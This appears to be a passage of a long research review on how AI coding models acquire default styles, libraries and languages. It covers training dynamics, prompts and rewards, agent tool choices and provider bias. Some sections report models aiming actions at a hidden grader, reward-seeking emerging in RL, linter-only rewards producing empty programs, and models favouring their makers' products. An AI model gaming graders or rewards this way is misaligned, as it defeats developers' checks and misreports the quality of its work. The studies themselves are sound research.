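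The team did find behaviour in the unmodified checkpoints that comes closer. In one example, a checkpoint added unrelated text-processing code to its program because a hidden grading script in its workspace checked for it. On tasks built to provoke such behaviour, the early and late checkpoints mentioned their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42%. The team picked the example for its clarity, and the tasks are not typical programming work, but the example shows that a model's belief about grading can lead it to add code that the task doesn't call for.

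### How a habit can spread without a direct reward

Reinforcement learning can change a model's style even if the model has no beliefs about its grader. If programs with a certain habit happen to earn more reward, the habit can spread along with whatever earned the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) gives a precise account of this effect.

Let s be 1 for a program that has the habit and 0 for a program that doesn't, so that the average of s is the habit's share. Let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies the probability of a program. Since the probabilities sum to one before and after the step, the average of ω is 1. The habit's new share is the average of ω·s, and the change is therefore

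average(ω·s) − average(ω) · average(s) = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive if training tends to favour programs with the habit, whatever the reason. It is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. The equation's second term accounts for changes in the trait itself during the step. That term is zero here because whether a given program contains an error handler doesn't depend on which checkpoint wrote it.

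For example, suppose that 40% of a model's programs have a broad error handler, and that 70% of these pass their tests, compared with 50% of the rest. Overall, 58% pass. If one training step makes every passing program 10% more likely, every failing program must become about 14% less likely so that the probabilities still sum to one. The share of programs with handlers then rises from 40% to 41.1%. If the two groups had passed equally often, as the earlier argument about names and comments assumed, the share would have stayed at 40%.

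Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's hidden quality. Traits that tended to occur in good answers became more common during training, while those that tended to occur in bad answers became rarer. A trait that no answer had could not spread. This means that reinforcement learning can only spread a coding habit that the model already shows, at least occasionally, after the earlier training stages.

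They then trained a Qwen model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. The covariance, estimated at every step, closely matched the measured change in how much a wrong suggestion swayed the model.

The equation accounts for a change but doesn't explain why the covariance exists. Computing ω requires the model from both before and after the step. A handler might become more common because it keeps programs from crashing, because careful programs have both handlers and correct logic, or because a change to the shared weights affects handlers as a side effect. All three would appear in the same covariance. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to add or remove the handlers while leaving the rest of each program alone, and see whether the reward changed.

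#### Why general habits have an advantage

Van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examine which training pressures make a trait spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such pressures. A toy model in *Physics of RL* supports the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes one trait, reward-seeking, more likely to emerge. Enough variety in the training allowed reasoning about reward to dominate by the end, even when it was very unlikely at the start.

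Training in a variety of environments, each a task with its own tools and grader, could favour general habits. As a rough calculation, suppose a developer runs 1,000 training steps. If they all use one environment, a trick that works only there gets 1,000 chances to earn reward. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 environments, the trick gets 10 chances, while a habit that helps a little everywhere still gets 1,000. Running the tests before submitting is such a habit, and so is finding out what the grader checks. A broad error handler could be another if crashes reduce reward in most environments and tests for exceptions are rare, but Karpathy's complaint depends on the same unmeasured condition.

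Selection can also reduce variety among correct programs. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives equations for RLVR in which a way of writing an answer becomes more likely if its advantage is above average and less likely if it is below. A correct but less general approach can therefore become less common. Suppose a model uses sorting for half of its problems and a record of items already seen for the other half, and the programs pass 90% and 60% of the time respectively. Training then makes sorting more common, even though most of the other programs were correct and may have been the better choice on some problems. The result resembles that of typicality bias, but it comes from a difference in reliability and involves no raters.

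### Matching the causes to coding habits

The metaphor experiments suggest that common choices of algorithm come from pretraining and that later stages strengthen some of them. Habits of form, such as describing every function, could come from SFT, since a few repeated examples were enough to instil even an absurd metaphor. Goodfire's work suggests that preference data could also produce narrow habits. Error handling is the habit most likely to come from reinforcement learning, because it can affect whether a program passes, and the Price equation shows how a small difference in pass rates would add up. PreciseCoder comes closest to a direct demonstration in code, since it changed the reward and the models' edits changed too.

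The OLMo 3 checkpoints would allow a more direct test of the rest. A researcher could give the same programming tasks to the base model and to the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR, testing the base model both with a plain prompt and with an assistant's opening such as "Sure! Happy to help." The researcher could then count descriptions, naming styles, error handlers and distinct algorithms in the programs that work. If descriptions jump at SFT and error handlers at RLVR, the two habits have different causes. If both already appear when the base model is given the assistant's opening, pretraining explains most of the effect.

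## Directing style by instructions and rewards, 2025–2026

A programmer who dislikes a model's default style can change the text the model reads or train the model further. Changing the text is much cheaper. The company behind a coding agent writes its system prompt, and users can add a file of project instructions. Anthropic's Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and OpenAI's Codex reads AGENTS.md. The project's existing code also influences what the model writes.

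### What companies tell their models

Claude Code's system prompt used to include an instruction to write no comments by default, and never more than one short line. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), older models often wrote incorrect comments without this rule. Anthropic accepted that the rule was wrong for some requests, such as those with very complex code that needed a longer explanation. The new instruction is to write code that "reads like the surrounding code" in its comment density, naming and idiom.

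The old rule led to the same result in every project, but the result of the new one depends on the files the model has read. An empty project has no code to match, so the model presumably goes back to its default style.

Instructions from different sources can also conflict. In transcripts of its staff using Claude Code, Anthropic found single requests containing both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The company reports that Claude can usually infer what the user wants, but that doing so takes more reasoning.

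Anthropic removed more than 80% of the system prompt for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 and reports "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations, but it does not name the evaluations or give scores. If they mostly test whether programs work, the result is little evidence of whether the comments improved.

Anthropic also publishes advice for people who write their own prompts. Its *Prompting best practices* covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, but its warning about over-engineering names only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It says these models tend to create extra files, unnecessary abstractions and flexibility that nobody requested. The guide tells readers to treat advice that names a model as measured on that model and to test it before using it with another, so the warning is weak evidence about current models.

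The guide's sample instruction against over-engineering tells the model not to add features, tidy nearby code or document code it didn't change. It also rules out error handling for situations that can't happen, and limits validation to the system's boundaries, such as user input and external services. A settings file that an administrator edits is such a boundary, so the validating version of the port-reading function follows the instruction, though checking the port again in a later function would not. The silent fallback to port 8080 arguably follows it too, because a malformed port can happen and the instruction limits where a program checks for errors but doesn't specify how it should report them.

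Anthropic also offers a prompt for reducing sameness in web design. It includes a warning that the model tends to converge on generic designs and an instruction to avoid fonts like Arial and Inter. Here too, Anthropic mentions only Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

OpenAI had already trained codex-1 to imitate human style. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) claims that the newer GPT-5-Codex follows AGENTS.md files better and writes higher-quality code without long instructions on style, but gives no figures for either claim. The later GPT-5.1-Codex still changed many lines unnecessarily in the debugging benchmark described above, so users may need to tell such a model to keep its edits small.

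### Instructions and examples compared

Bohr measured how far a system prompt can change a model's style. He asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a Python command-line tool that checks a folder of data files, computes statistics and saves the results. The system prompt was empty in one condition and contained written instructions, two short example functions, or both in the others. The instructions asked for the minimum code that works, with no defensive code unless required and no descriptions of functions whose purpose was obvious. Bohr then gave the model its own program and asked it to improve the readability, maintainability and error handling. He ran 40 sessions in each condition.

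| System prompt | Tokens in first version | Functions and classes with a description | Defensive constructs per 100 lines | Tokens added in revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2,560 | 99.6% | 4.9 | 266 |
| Examples | 2,036 | 99.5% | 4.8 | 268 |
| Instructions | 1,113 | 37.9% | 6.4 | 175 |
| Both | 759 | 28.0% | 7.3 | 126 |

The instructions shortened the first version by 56%, the examples by 20%, and both together by 70%. With the examples alone, the model still described nearly every function and split the program into more functions than it did with an empty prompt.

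Bohr attributes the apparent increase in defensive code under instructions that discouraged it to the programs being shorter. If the number of lines fell in proportion to the number of tokens, these programs had about 43% fewer defensive constructs than those written with an empty prompt, and programs written with both instructions and examples had about 56% fewer.

Bohr concludes that instructions continue to limit a program's growth during revision, while examples affect only the first version. This holds for the number of tokens added, but not for percentage growth, which was 10% with an empty prompt, 13% with examples, 16% with instructions and 17% with both. The safer conclusion is that most of the initial reduction in length survived revision, since programs written under the instructions were still 54% shorter afterward than those written with an empty prompt.

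The experiment covers one model, one task and one revision. Of the 320 programs, 317 passed the functional test. But the test used a single five-row file and accepted any non-empty results file, so it could not show whether the missing error handling would have mattered.

### Quality instructions at equal cost

Bohr's instructions named visible features of the code. A more general request, such as one for maintainable code, may work less well. Kadam tested this in the experimental half of his review, using Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two Gemma 4 models. He counted maintainability issues with a static analyser, which looks for problems in source code without running it.

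With a single attempt per task, adding an instruction about quality increased the number of issues in all four models' code. The code had 21 to 29 issues per 1,000 lines without the instruction and 4 to 7 more with it. The programs were also 9% to 14% longer, but length alone can't explain an increase per line. The instruction hardly changed the programs' complexity or the readability scores that another language model gave them.

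Every prompt in the maintainability test already stated the benchmark's requirement, for example about naming or comments. The experiment therefore shows that adding a general instruction to a specific one had little effect. It does not show that asking for quality has no effect when the prompt doesn't already do so. In an earlier study that Kadam reviews, telling the model to act as a programmer who follows best practices for maintainability reduced linter warnings and complexity, though slightly fewer programs were correct.

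Meeting one requirement can also make it harder to meet another. On a benchmark that combined five requirements, almost no model wrote correct programs that met all five. Models also followed requests less reliably when the requests went against their usual style.

Many proposed remedies call the model several times, so comparing them with a single attempt is unfair. Kadam therefore compared them with best-of-n sampling at the same number of calls. This method samples n programs, discards any that fail the example tests in the prompt, and keeps the one with the lowest total of analyser warnings, weighted by importance. The table shows results for Gemma 4 31B with four calls, except in the first row.

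| Method | Issues per 1,000 lines | Complexity | Readability score, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.7 |
| Quality instruction, best of four | 24.7 | 8.9 | 4.0 |
| Model criticises and revises its own code | 24.6 | 9.2 | 4.2 |
| Separate reviewer | 23.1 | 8.8 | 4.2 |
| Model fixes analyser warnings | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.5 |

Every method improved the code compared with a single attempt. Choosing the best of four ordinary programs left fewer issues than adding an instruction, self-criticism or a reviewer. Repeatedly showing the model the analyser's warnings about its code removed the most issues, but the code scored lower for readability than the best of four. The same was true on all four models. However, a language model gave these readability scores. When people rated a sample of the programs, the difference between the two methods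 was within the margin of error, so it is unclear whether programmers would notice it.

Kadam then tested 66 published techniques for improving maintainability, speed or security on Gemma 4 31B. Of these, 51 had a better average result than a single attempt. Only one was better than best-of-n by more than the margin of error, while 22 were worse. With 66 comparisons, one or two such wins would be expected by chance.

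Best-of-n had an advantage in the maintainability comparisons because it selected programs partly by their Pylint warnings, and the techniques aimed at maintainability were then judged by their Pylint scores. It didn't have this advantage for speed or security, which Kadam measured by running the programs. The comparisons also gave each technique an equal number of calls, although some calls use many more tokens than others.

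Choosing a different model may help as much as any of these techniques. Across 13 current models, those that solved more new contest problems also wrote code with fewer maintainability issues (correlation −0.96). The speed of the code hardly improved with capability.

Only 70 of the 628 studies in the review measured any aspect of code quality besides the one their technique was meant to improve, so a technique that makes code more secure might also make it harder to read without anyone noticing.

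### Rewards from linters and static checks

Developers can also train a style preference into the weights by using a linter or another static check as the reward in reinforcement learning. A model can exploit such a reward by writing no code, because an empty program triggers no warnings. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) describes early experiments in which the reward depended only on code quality. The model learned to produce empty programs, or only comments, which received the highest scores.

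GRPO would strongly encourage this. Suppose seven of eight attempts are working programs with a few warnings, each scoring 0.8 for quality, and the eighth is a single comment that scores 1. The mean is 0.825 and the standard deviation is about 0.066. The comment gets an advantage of +2.65 and each working program gets −0.38, so training makes the comment more likely even though it does nothing.

The study's remedy was to add a reward for working code. If developers multiply the quality score by a test result of 0 or 1, the comment gets 0 and each working program gets 0.8. If they add the two, the comment gets 1 and each working program gets 1.8. Both methods favour the working programs in this group. When a task is too hard for any attempt to pass, however, multiplication gives every attempt 0, so the model learns nothing, while addition favours the comment, as the quality score alone does.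 *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends making rewards for secondary goals conditional on correct execution where possible.

Requiring programs to pass tests rules out empty ones, but a model can still satisfy an analyser without improving the code much. Kadam trained the two Gemma models with GRPO, rewarding a program only if it passed its tests and had no analyser warnings. With four attempts per task, the trained models' code had about a third fewer maintainability issues than best-of-four samples from the original models. Any change in complexity was within the margin of error, and readability scores changed little. In another study in his review, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that a security and quality analyser had passed.

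Static checks can also substitute for running tests, and they take less compute. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Two were ordinary models that write from left to right, and two were diffusion models, which refine many positions in a program at once. The team trained each model with one reward at a time and then measured how many benchmark problems it solved.

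Rewarding static checks alone raised the HumanEval score of Dream-Coder, a diffusion model, from 70.1% to 73.8%, but lowered that of Qwen2.5-Coder from 88.4% to 85.4%. Test rewards raised Qwen2.5-Coder's score to 91.5%. Rewarding only static checks did not make the models start writing empty programs, and for some models, static checks cut training time by up to half. Ouyang and colleagues measured correctness, so it remains unknown whether the models also learned a tidier style.

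Training DiffuCoder, the other diffusion model, with a reward that only required valid syntax lowered its HumanEval score from 65.2% to 49.4%. The team suggests the model may have exploited the reward because it was too easy to satisfy. Whether a static check is safe as the only reward seems to depend on the model and on how hard the check is to pass without solving the task.

### Reward models for readability

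A linter applies fixed rules, but readability also depends on things like whether a name is helpful. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained reward models to judge code on five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability together with maintainability. Much of their data came from GitHub commits that changed one file for one purpose. They used the version after each commit as the preferred answer and the version before it as the rejected one. Language models checked the purpose of each change and wrote a request that the code could answer.

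The reward models learned from more than 350,000 pairs of programs, using the formula given earlier for raters' choices. Most training examples included a prompt specifying the criterion to judge, so one model can score the same program separately for speed and readability.

On about 1,500 pairs that tested readability and maintainability, the largest Themis model, with 32 billion weights, scored the improved version higher 87.6% of the time. The best existing reward models did so about 75% of the time. Several others were close to the 50% expected from guessing, so using them to reward readable code would mostly reward random differences.

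The labels reflect what maintainers accepted as an improvement. This is probably a better guide than a count of warnings, but it also measures convention. The training commits date from before March 2019, so they don't reflect conventions that spread later. Accuracy on pairs written mostly by people doesn't guarantee that a model trained on these rewards will write readable code, because training may produce programs unlike any in the data.

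*CodeScaler* (2026) reports that a model sometimes writes incomplete programs early in training, and that a learned reward model may give high scores to code that looks plausible but has broken syntax. The team accepts code only from a single, well-defined block and checks it before scoring. It replaces anything that fails with an empty program, which receives a clear penalty. Under the quality-only reward above, by contrast, an empty program was the best possible answer.

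The length bias described earlier is another likely weakness. Kadam found no study of code that controls for this bias when using a language model's readability judgements as rewards.

### Learning one programmer's style

A reward model of this kind learns what many maintainers prefer. *MPCODER* (Dai, Yao and colleagues, 2024) instead tried to make one model write in the individual styles of many programmers. It used CodeLlama with 7 billion weights and Java programs from a teaching website. One dataset had 50 users with an average of 115 programs each, and the other had 1,121 users with an average of 31.

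The model was first trained to recognise 25 formatting and naming rules from Checkstyle, a Java linter. A small set of numbers for each user was then trained on that user's programs, along with a shared component that adjusts the model's token probabilities to suit the user. Each additional user requires about 20,000 numbers, compared with billions for a separate copy of the model.

To compare two programs, the team recorded how far each one broke 24 style rules. The style score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two lists, p and q:

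score = 1 − ½ · [KL(p ‖ m) + KL(q ‖ m)], where m = (p + q)/2

Identical lists score 1. Suppose there are only two rules, and one programmer's list is (1, 0) while the other's is (0.5, 0.5). Then m is (0.75, 0.25), and with base-2 logarithms the score is about 0.69. The measure treats personal style as a pattern of departures from a shared guide, so it doesn't capture which algorithm or library a programmer would choose.

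| Training data | Style score before → after | Java problems solved before → after |
|---|---|---|
| About 115 programs per user | 48.7 → 64.5 | 30.5% → 31.3% |
| About 31 programs per user | 46.3 → 66.2 | 30.5% → 26.2% |

Dai and colleagues found a large gain in style in both datasets, and a loss of correctness only where they had few programs per user. Fine-tuning a separate model for each user gave a similar style score on the larger histories but reduced correctness in both datasets. Five people also judged which of two programs was closer in style to a reference, and their choices ranked the methods in the same order as the style score.

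The study used student exercises and a 2023 model, so the exact trade-off may not apply to current agents. A current model can also read a programmer's earlier files without being trained on them. But the result shows that a model can learn a style other than the majority's, and that it may lose some ability when trained on little data.

### When a repository departs from best practice

Anthropic's new rule for comments puts the repository's conventions ahead of general advice. This is easy to justify for arbitrary conventions. If a Python project uses `userCount` throughout, using `user_count` in a new function makes the project harder to read, even though most Python programmers would choose that name. PEP 8 sets the same priority.

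Error handling is different because the choice of style affects how the program behaves. Suppose every function that reads a setting in an old project silently falls back to a default. A model that matches the surrounding code will write the port-reading function the same way, and a typo in the port will again go unlogged. If the model instead follows general best practice, it will report the error, but the project will then handle bad settings in two ways, and other code may rely on the server always starting.

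Models need access to the repository. In one study that Kadam reviews, GPT-3.5 reused none of a project's own functions when they were not provided, and wrote redundant new ones. But in another, models given code from the repository copied functions from it, sometimes in place of the one they were supposed to write, and made programs too complicated. In the 2021 Codex experiment, buggy examples in the prompt also led to worse code.

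No published experiment appears to compare telling a model to match the repository with telling it to follow best practice on tasks where the two conflict. Until there is one, it seems reasonable to take names, layout and comment density from the surrounding code, and to write down any existing practice that new code should not copy. This fits Anthropic's advice to use CLAUDE.md mainly for a project's pitfalls and leave out what the model can see in the project. In the old project, the file could include a rule that new code must reject malformed settings, even though the existing modules replace them with defaults.

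## Default languages, libraries and services, 2025–2026

*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested four agents from two companies on six coding choices, such as how to write field names. When the project contained no example of a choice, the agents picked the same option for that choice in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing code used the opposite option, they followed that code in 359 of 360 runs.

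Users often don't specify field names, which are easy to change early on. They often don't specify a project's programming language, libraries or outside services either, and those are much harder to replace.

### Python where other languages fit better

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, first posted in March 2025) tested eight models released between 2022 and October 2024, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers took problems from six benchmarks, removed any that named a language, and asked each model for three solutions to each. The models used Python for 90% to 97% of the problems.

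Python is a sensible choice for short exercises, so the team also asked for initial code for five projects where speed or low-level control matters more, including a low-latency trading platform and a web server that handles many requests at once. Each model answered each request 100 times. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, or 58%. Some sources misquote this figure as a share of programs. No model used Rust, a language designed for fast programs that avoid memory errors.

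When the team asked for a ranking of languages for the same projects, the models seldom ranked Python highly and sometimes left it out. The language a model ranked first was the one it used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. A likely reason is that a request for a ranking resembles the start of an article comparing languages, while a request for code resembles the start of a tutorial, and tutorials are often in Python. A user can therefore ask for a recommendation first and then name that language in the request for code.

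### Python's share of GitHub

Twist and colleagues argue that Python's popularity on GitHub doesn't explain models' preference for it. Python didn't have the most contributors there until 2024, so a model trained on an even sample of GitHub should use a wider mix of languages. They think model developers probably favour Python when selecting training data or encourage it in post-training.

The evidence supports the first part of the argument. StarCoder's training mixture, for example, contained less Python than Java, and contributor numbers are too close to explain such a strong preference. When TypeScript overtook Python in August 2025, it led by about 42,000 contributors out of 2.63 million, according to Linuxiac's *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub's #1 Programming Language in 2025*.

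A model's choice of language depends on which language is common in text that resembles the request, and this can differ greatly from the language's share of all code. The models' use of Python therefore doesn't show that developers favoured it. In the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's default changed with the wording of the problem. On AixBench, a benchmark with Java solutions, it used Java for 53.5% of the problems and Python for 38.8%, although the descriptions named no language. On the other five benchmarks, every model used Python for at least 93.5% of the problems.

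Later training stages can also magnify a modest lead. Suppose Python accounts for 30% of the code in text similar to the request, and seven other languages account for 10% each. Typicality bias raises each share to the power 1 + α/β. If α/β is 3, Python's share becomes 0.3⁴ / (0.3⁴ + 7 · 0.1⁴), or 92%, without any deliberate preference for Python.

Post-training may still contribute, since many of the exercises and tests that developers train models on are in Python. Comparing OLMo 3 checkpoints, as suggested earlier, could also test this if the tasks didn't specify a language.

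### Popular libraries

A library is a package of ready-made code that a program imports. Twist and colleagues tested which libraries models prefer, using 525 Python tasks whose descriptions didn't name the libraries in the reference solution. Models used NumPy, a library for numerical computing, in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. Depending on the model, these made up as much as 45% of the tasks for which it imported NumPy.

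A program that differs from the reference may still be a good solution. The prompt also told the models to use an external library, although their preferences were similar with a less strict prompt. The team was surprised that each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries, but the reference solutions used 34, so the low number may reflect the tasks.

In open-ended projects, 88% of the programs that started a web server used Flask, released in 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, released in 2018, although FastAPI was gaining GitHub stars much faster. For a program that collects data from web pages, all eight models used the same two libraries every time. The models were slow to follow programmers' growing interest in newer libraries. Stars measure attention, though, so this doesn't show that the newer libraries were better choices.

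### What coding agents install

These models only wrote code for a user to read or copy. An agent also installs the library and configures the service, so its choice takes effect unless somebody objects. Ong and Vikati (2026) surveyed such choices for the research company Amplifying in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*. They gave Claude Code open-ended requests such as "add user authentication" in four small new projects, using three models, and collected 2,430 responses. They could identify one main choice in 2,073 of them.

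Claude Code's choices were highly concentrated in some categories. For continuous integration, which runs a project's tests automatically after each change, it chose GitHub Actions in 94% of cases. It chose Stripe for 91% of payment systems and shadcn/ui for 90% of interface components. Overall, though, its most common choice was to write the component itself, which it did in 12% of cases. It did so for 69% of feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a program on or off.

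Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, from July 2026, repeated the requests with two newer models. The table gives the share of choices in which each model wrote its own code.

| Model | Training data ends | All categories | Caching | Authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | August 2025 | 11.0% | 0% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 11.8% | 27% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 13.7% | 33% | 42% |
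| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 20.5% | 46% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 21.4% | 57% | 64% |

Caching means storing recent results so that a program doesn't have to compute or fetch them again. When asked to add caching to a Python project, Sonnet 4.5 proposed Redis, a widely used data store that runs as a separate program. Fable 5 instead wrote a small cache in the project's own memory, with a note that this suited a program running as a single process and that Redis could replace it later.

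The test projects probably encouraged this. They were small and had no users, so a simple cache was often enough. They also had no accounts with outside companies. In one case, Fable 5 wrote its own login system because the service it would otherwise have used required an account that only the user could create. About a third of its custom components came with a note naming a product that could replace them. The rise between generations is harder to attribute to the projects, because every model received the same ones.

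Fable 5 chose GitHub Actions in all 55 cases and Stripe in all 21. Amplifying presents this as a gain for both, but a true share of about 85% could also produce 21 out of 21, so Stripe's position may not have changed. The share of shadcn/ui fell to 52%. Fable 5 always used it in one project and always used a competitor, Mantine, in another, so the type of project matters as much as the category.

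Organisations also report building more of their own software. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. But purchased software's share of US investment rose over the same period.

### Agents from different companies

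Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compared Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex on 12 categories in March 2026. The agents' most common choice was the same in seven categories, and in six of those it was custom code. Two differences involved products that the agents' makers had bought. Codex chose OpenAI's Statsig for 27% of feature-flag requests, and Claude Code never chose it. Claude Code chose Anthropic's Bun for 63% of requests about JavaScript tools, compared with 13% for Codex. The Bun comparison had only 30 responses per agent, and Amplifying says that documentation or training data could also explain both gaps.

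Amplifying (2026) sells analysis to developer-tool companies, including advice on getting agents to choose their products. The company benefits from results like these because its customers have reason to worry about agents that write their own components. Claude Code also classified its own answers in the February survey. The researchers checked 50 answers it had labelled as custom code, and about 80% clearly were.

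The closest replication is a survey by Armature, summarised by Pinggy. It found that Claude Code wrote its own component 19% of the time, compared with 10% for Codex and Cursor. That nine-point gap is wider than the five-point gap Amplifying found between agents (33% and 28%), and Armature also sells services to tool makers. No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison across generations of Claude.

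In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026), university researchers Catal, Wolf and colleagues tested whether models favour their makers' products. They designed 20 tasks, such as storing files, that several cloud companies' services could perform equally well. They measured how often a model used its maker's services, then subtracted how often, on average, three models whose developers had no known tie to any of those companies used those same services. The subtraction accounts for popularity, which might lead a model to use Google's services but should affect the other models too.

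Six of the ten models with such ties significantly favoured their own company or its partner when they answered directly. The largest difference was 18.8 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When that model wrote ten files as an agent, the difference rose to 39.2 points. If its first file used a Google service, four later files with unrelated jobs also used one about 90% of the time. Listing the alternatives in the prompt didn't reliably reduce the preference. The study included no Claude models, so it can't confirm the result for Bun, but it makes a link between ownership and defaults more plausible.

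### Choices in existing projects

Most of this evidence comes from new projects, but *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that agents proposed to established public projects. Only 1.3% added a library that the project didn't already require. The changes imported 3,988 different external libraries, far more than the models used in the earlier benchmark.

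This variety probably comes mostly from the projects. An agent that fixes a Flask application will import Flask, whatever framework it would choose for a new one. The low rate of new dependencies fits the finding that agents tend to write their own code, but many of the changes may have been too small to need another library.

### The adoption feedback loop

Defaults could reinforce themselves. An assistant suggests a popular library, more projects adopt it, and some of their code becomes public. AI developers then train the next model on this code, and the new model suggests the library even more often.

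How much assistants increase a popular library's share depends on how programmers who don't use them to choose a library make that choice. Suppose programmers starting new projects prefer library A to library B by 60% to 40%. If assistants then make the choice in half of new projects and always pick A, its share rises to 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.6, or 80%. It stays there if the other programmers keep their old preferences. If they instead choose each library in proportion to its current share, A rises to 90% in the next round and 95% in the one after, and B gradually disappears from new projects.

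The best-known evidence that AI assistance affects which technologies developers adopt comes from GitHub, where the number of TypeScript contributors grew by 66% in a year. GitHub's Andrea Griffiths attributes this partly to a "convenience loop", in which developers move to technologies that AI makes easy to use, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Data Shows AI Tools Creating "Convenience Loops" That Reshape Developer Language* (2026). However, GitHub sells a coding assistant, and the growth alone doesn't show what caused it. Models' default choices alone also explain it poorly, since TypeScript overtook Python even though the models in the language study strongly favored Python.

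The evidence that assistants' output reaches public code is stronger. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote 29% to 30% of the Python functions by US contributors at the end of 2024. The estimate doesn't show which libraries those functions used. Model developers remove duplicates and filter the code before training, so a library's share of public projects may differ from its share of the training data.

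Models work better with technologies that have a lot of public code. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025), Gu, Liang and colleagues gave five models 3,011 programming problems in nine languages. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 79.8% in Python, 71.2% in Rust and 24.3% in Erlang. Most of its Erlang failures were programs that didn't compile. Rust is much less popular than Python but did nearly as well, so the disadvantage may be severe only for languages with very little code. The study tested models from 2024 and 2025 and did not follow adoption over time, so its results support only part of the loop.

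Differences between model generations are evidence against a loop that only strengthens established tools. In Amplifying's JavaScript project, Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma, a database library from 2019, in 79% of cases. Opus 4.6 always chose Drizzle, from 2022, although Amplifying lists the same training cutoff for both models. For background jobs in Python, Celery, from 2009, fell from 100% of choices to zero. These figures rest on few responses, but a model that followed the accumulated volume of public code would probably not have switched so fast. Custom code also interrupts the loop, because a project with its own cache adds no users to any caching library.

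Agents can also look things up while they work. In Armature's survey, they repeatedly rejected the email service Mailgun after reading a page about a limit on its free plan. A company can change such a page in a day, without waiting for a new model. If most developers still accept the same few defaults, many programs will share dependencies, and a fault in one dependency could affect all the programs that use it.

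### New libraries and outdated interfaces

A model can't learn to default to a library released after its training data ends. Fable 5's data ends in January 2026, so the model could find out about a library released that spring only through a search, the project's files or the user. A new library also has few public examples for later models to learn from, and programmers will write fewer of them if assistants rarely suggest the library.

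Even among established libraries, a model may write better code with one than with another. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) tested six models on 170 libraries and found significant differences in code quality in 11% of the pairs of similar libraries. In one pair, code using the other library scored about 85% higher than code using Shapely, a geometry library of similar popularity. The paper warns that developers will gradually abandon libraries that models use badly. It didn't compare old libraries with new ones, however, so it doesn't measure how large a disadvantage newcomers face.

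A familiar library can also change after a model is trained, and the model may then call functions that no longer exist, as early models called deprecated ones. Programmers limit this risk by specifying which version a project requires, so that a later release doesn't break the program. In the public projects that Twist and Zhang studied, agents specified a version for 75% of the dependencies they added. An earlier study found that models mentioned versions in only about 9% of conversations about libraries. However, an agent that recalls the version number from its training data may start the project with an old release. It can avoid this by checking the library's current documentation before installing it.

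## Changes in public code, 2019–2026

Several research teams have examined finished software directly to see whether its code has become more alike, since the fact that a model's output varies little doesn't show that it has. Their results seem to conflict, largely because the teams compared different things.

### Measures of similarity

A common way to compare the literal text of programs is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It represents each program as a vector, a list with one number for each word in the whole collection. In the simplest version, the number is

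tf · ln(N / df)

where tf is how often the word occurs in the program, N is the number of programs, and df is the number of programs that contain the word. In a collection of 100 programs, a word that appears in all of them gets ln 1, which is zero. A word that occurs once in the program and appears in 10 programs overall gets ln 10, or about 2.3. Sharing an unusual word therefore makes two programs much more similar than sharing `import` does.

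Cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity described earlier, compares the vectors. For example, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) have a similarity of 4 / (√5 · √5), or 0.8, so their distance is 0.2. Programs with no words in common have a distance of 1.

TF-IDF misses the similarity between programs that do the same thing in different words. Embeddings from a model trained on code can capture some of it. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) used both, with embeddings from a model built for code search. To check that the two measure different things, he compared 25 programs, one for each combination of five machine-learning methods and five naming schemes.

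| Pair of programs | TF-IDF distance | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Different methods, same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

TF-IDF responded mostly to the names, while the embeddings responded mostly to the method. Real programs differ in many ways at once, so embedding distance is only a rough measure of how much their methods differ.

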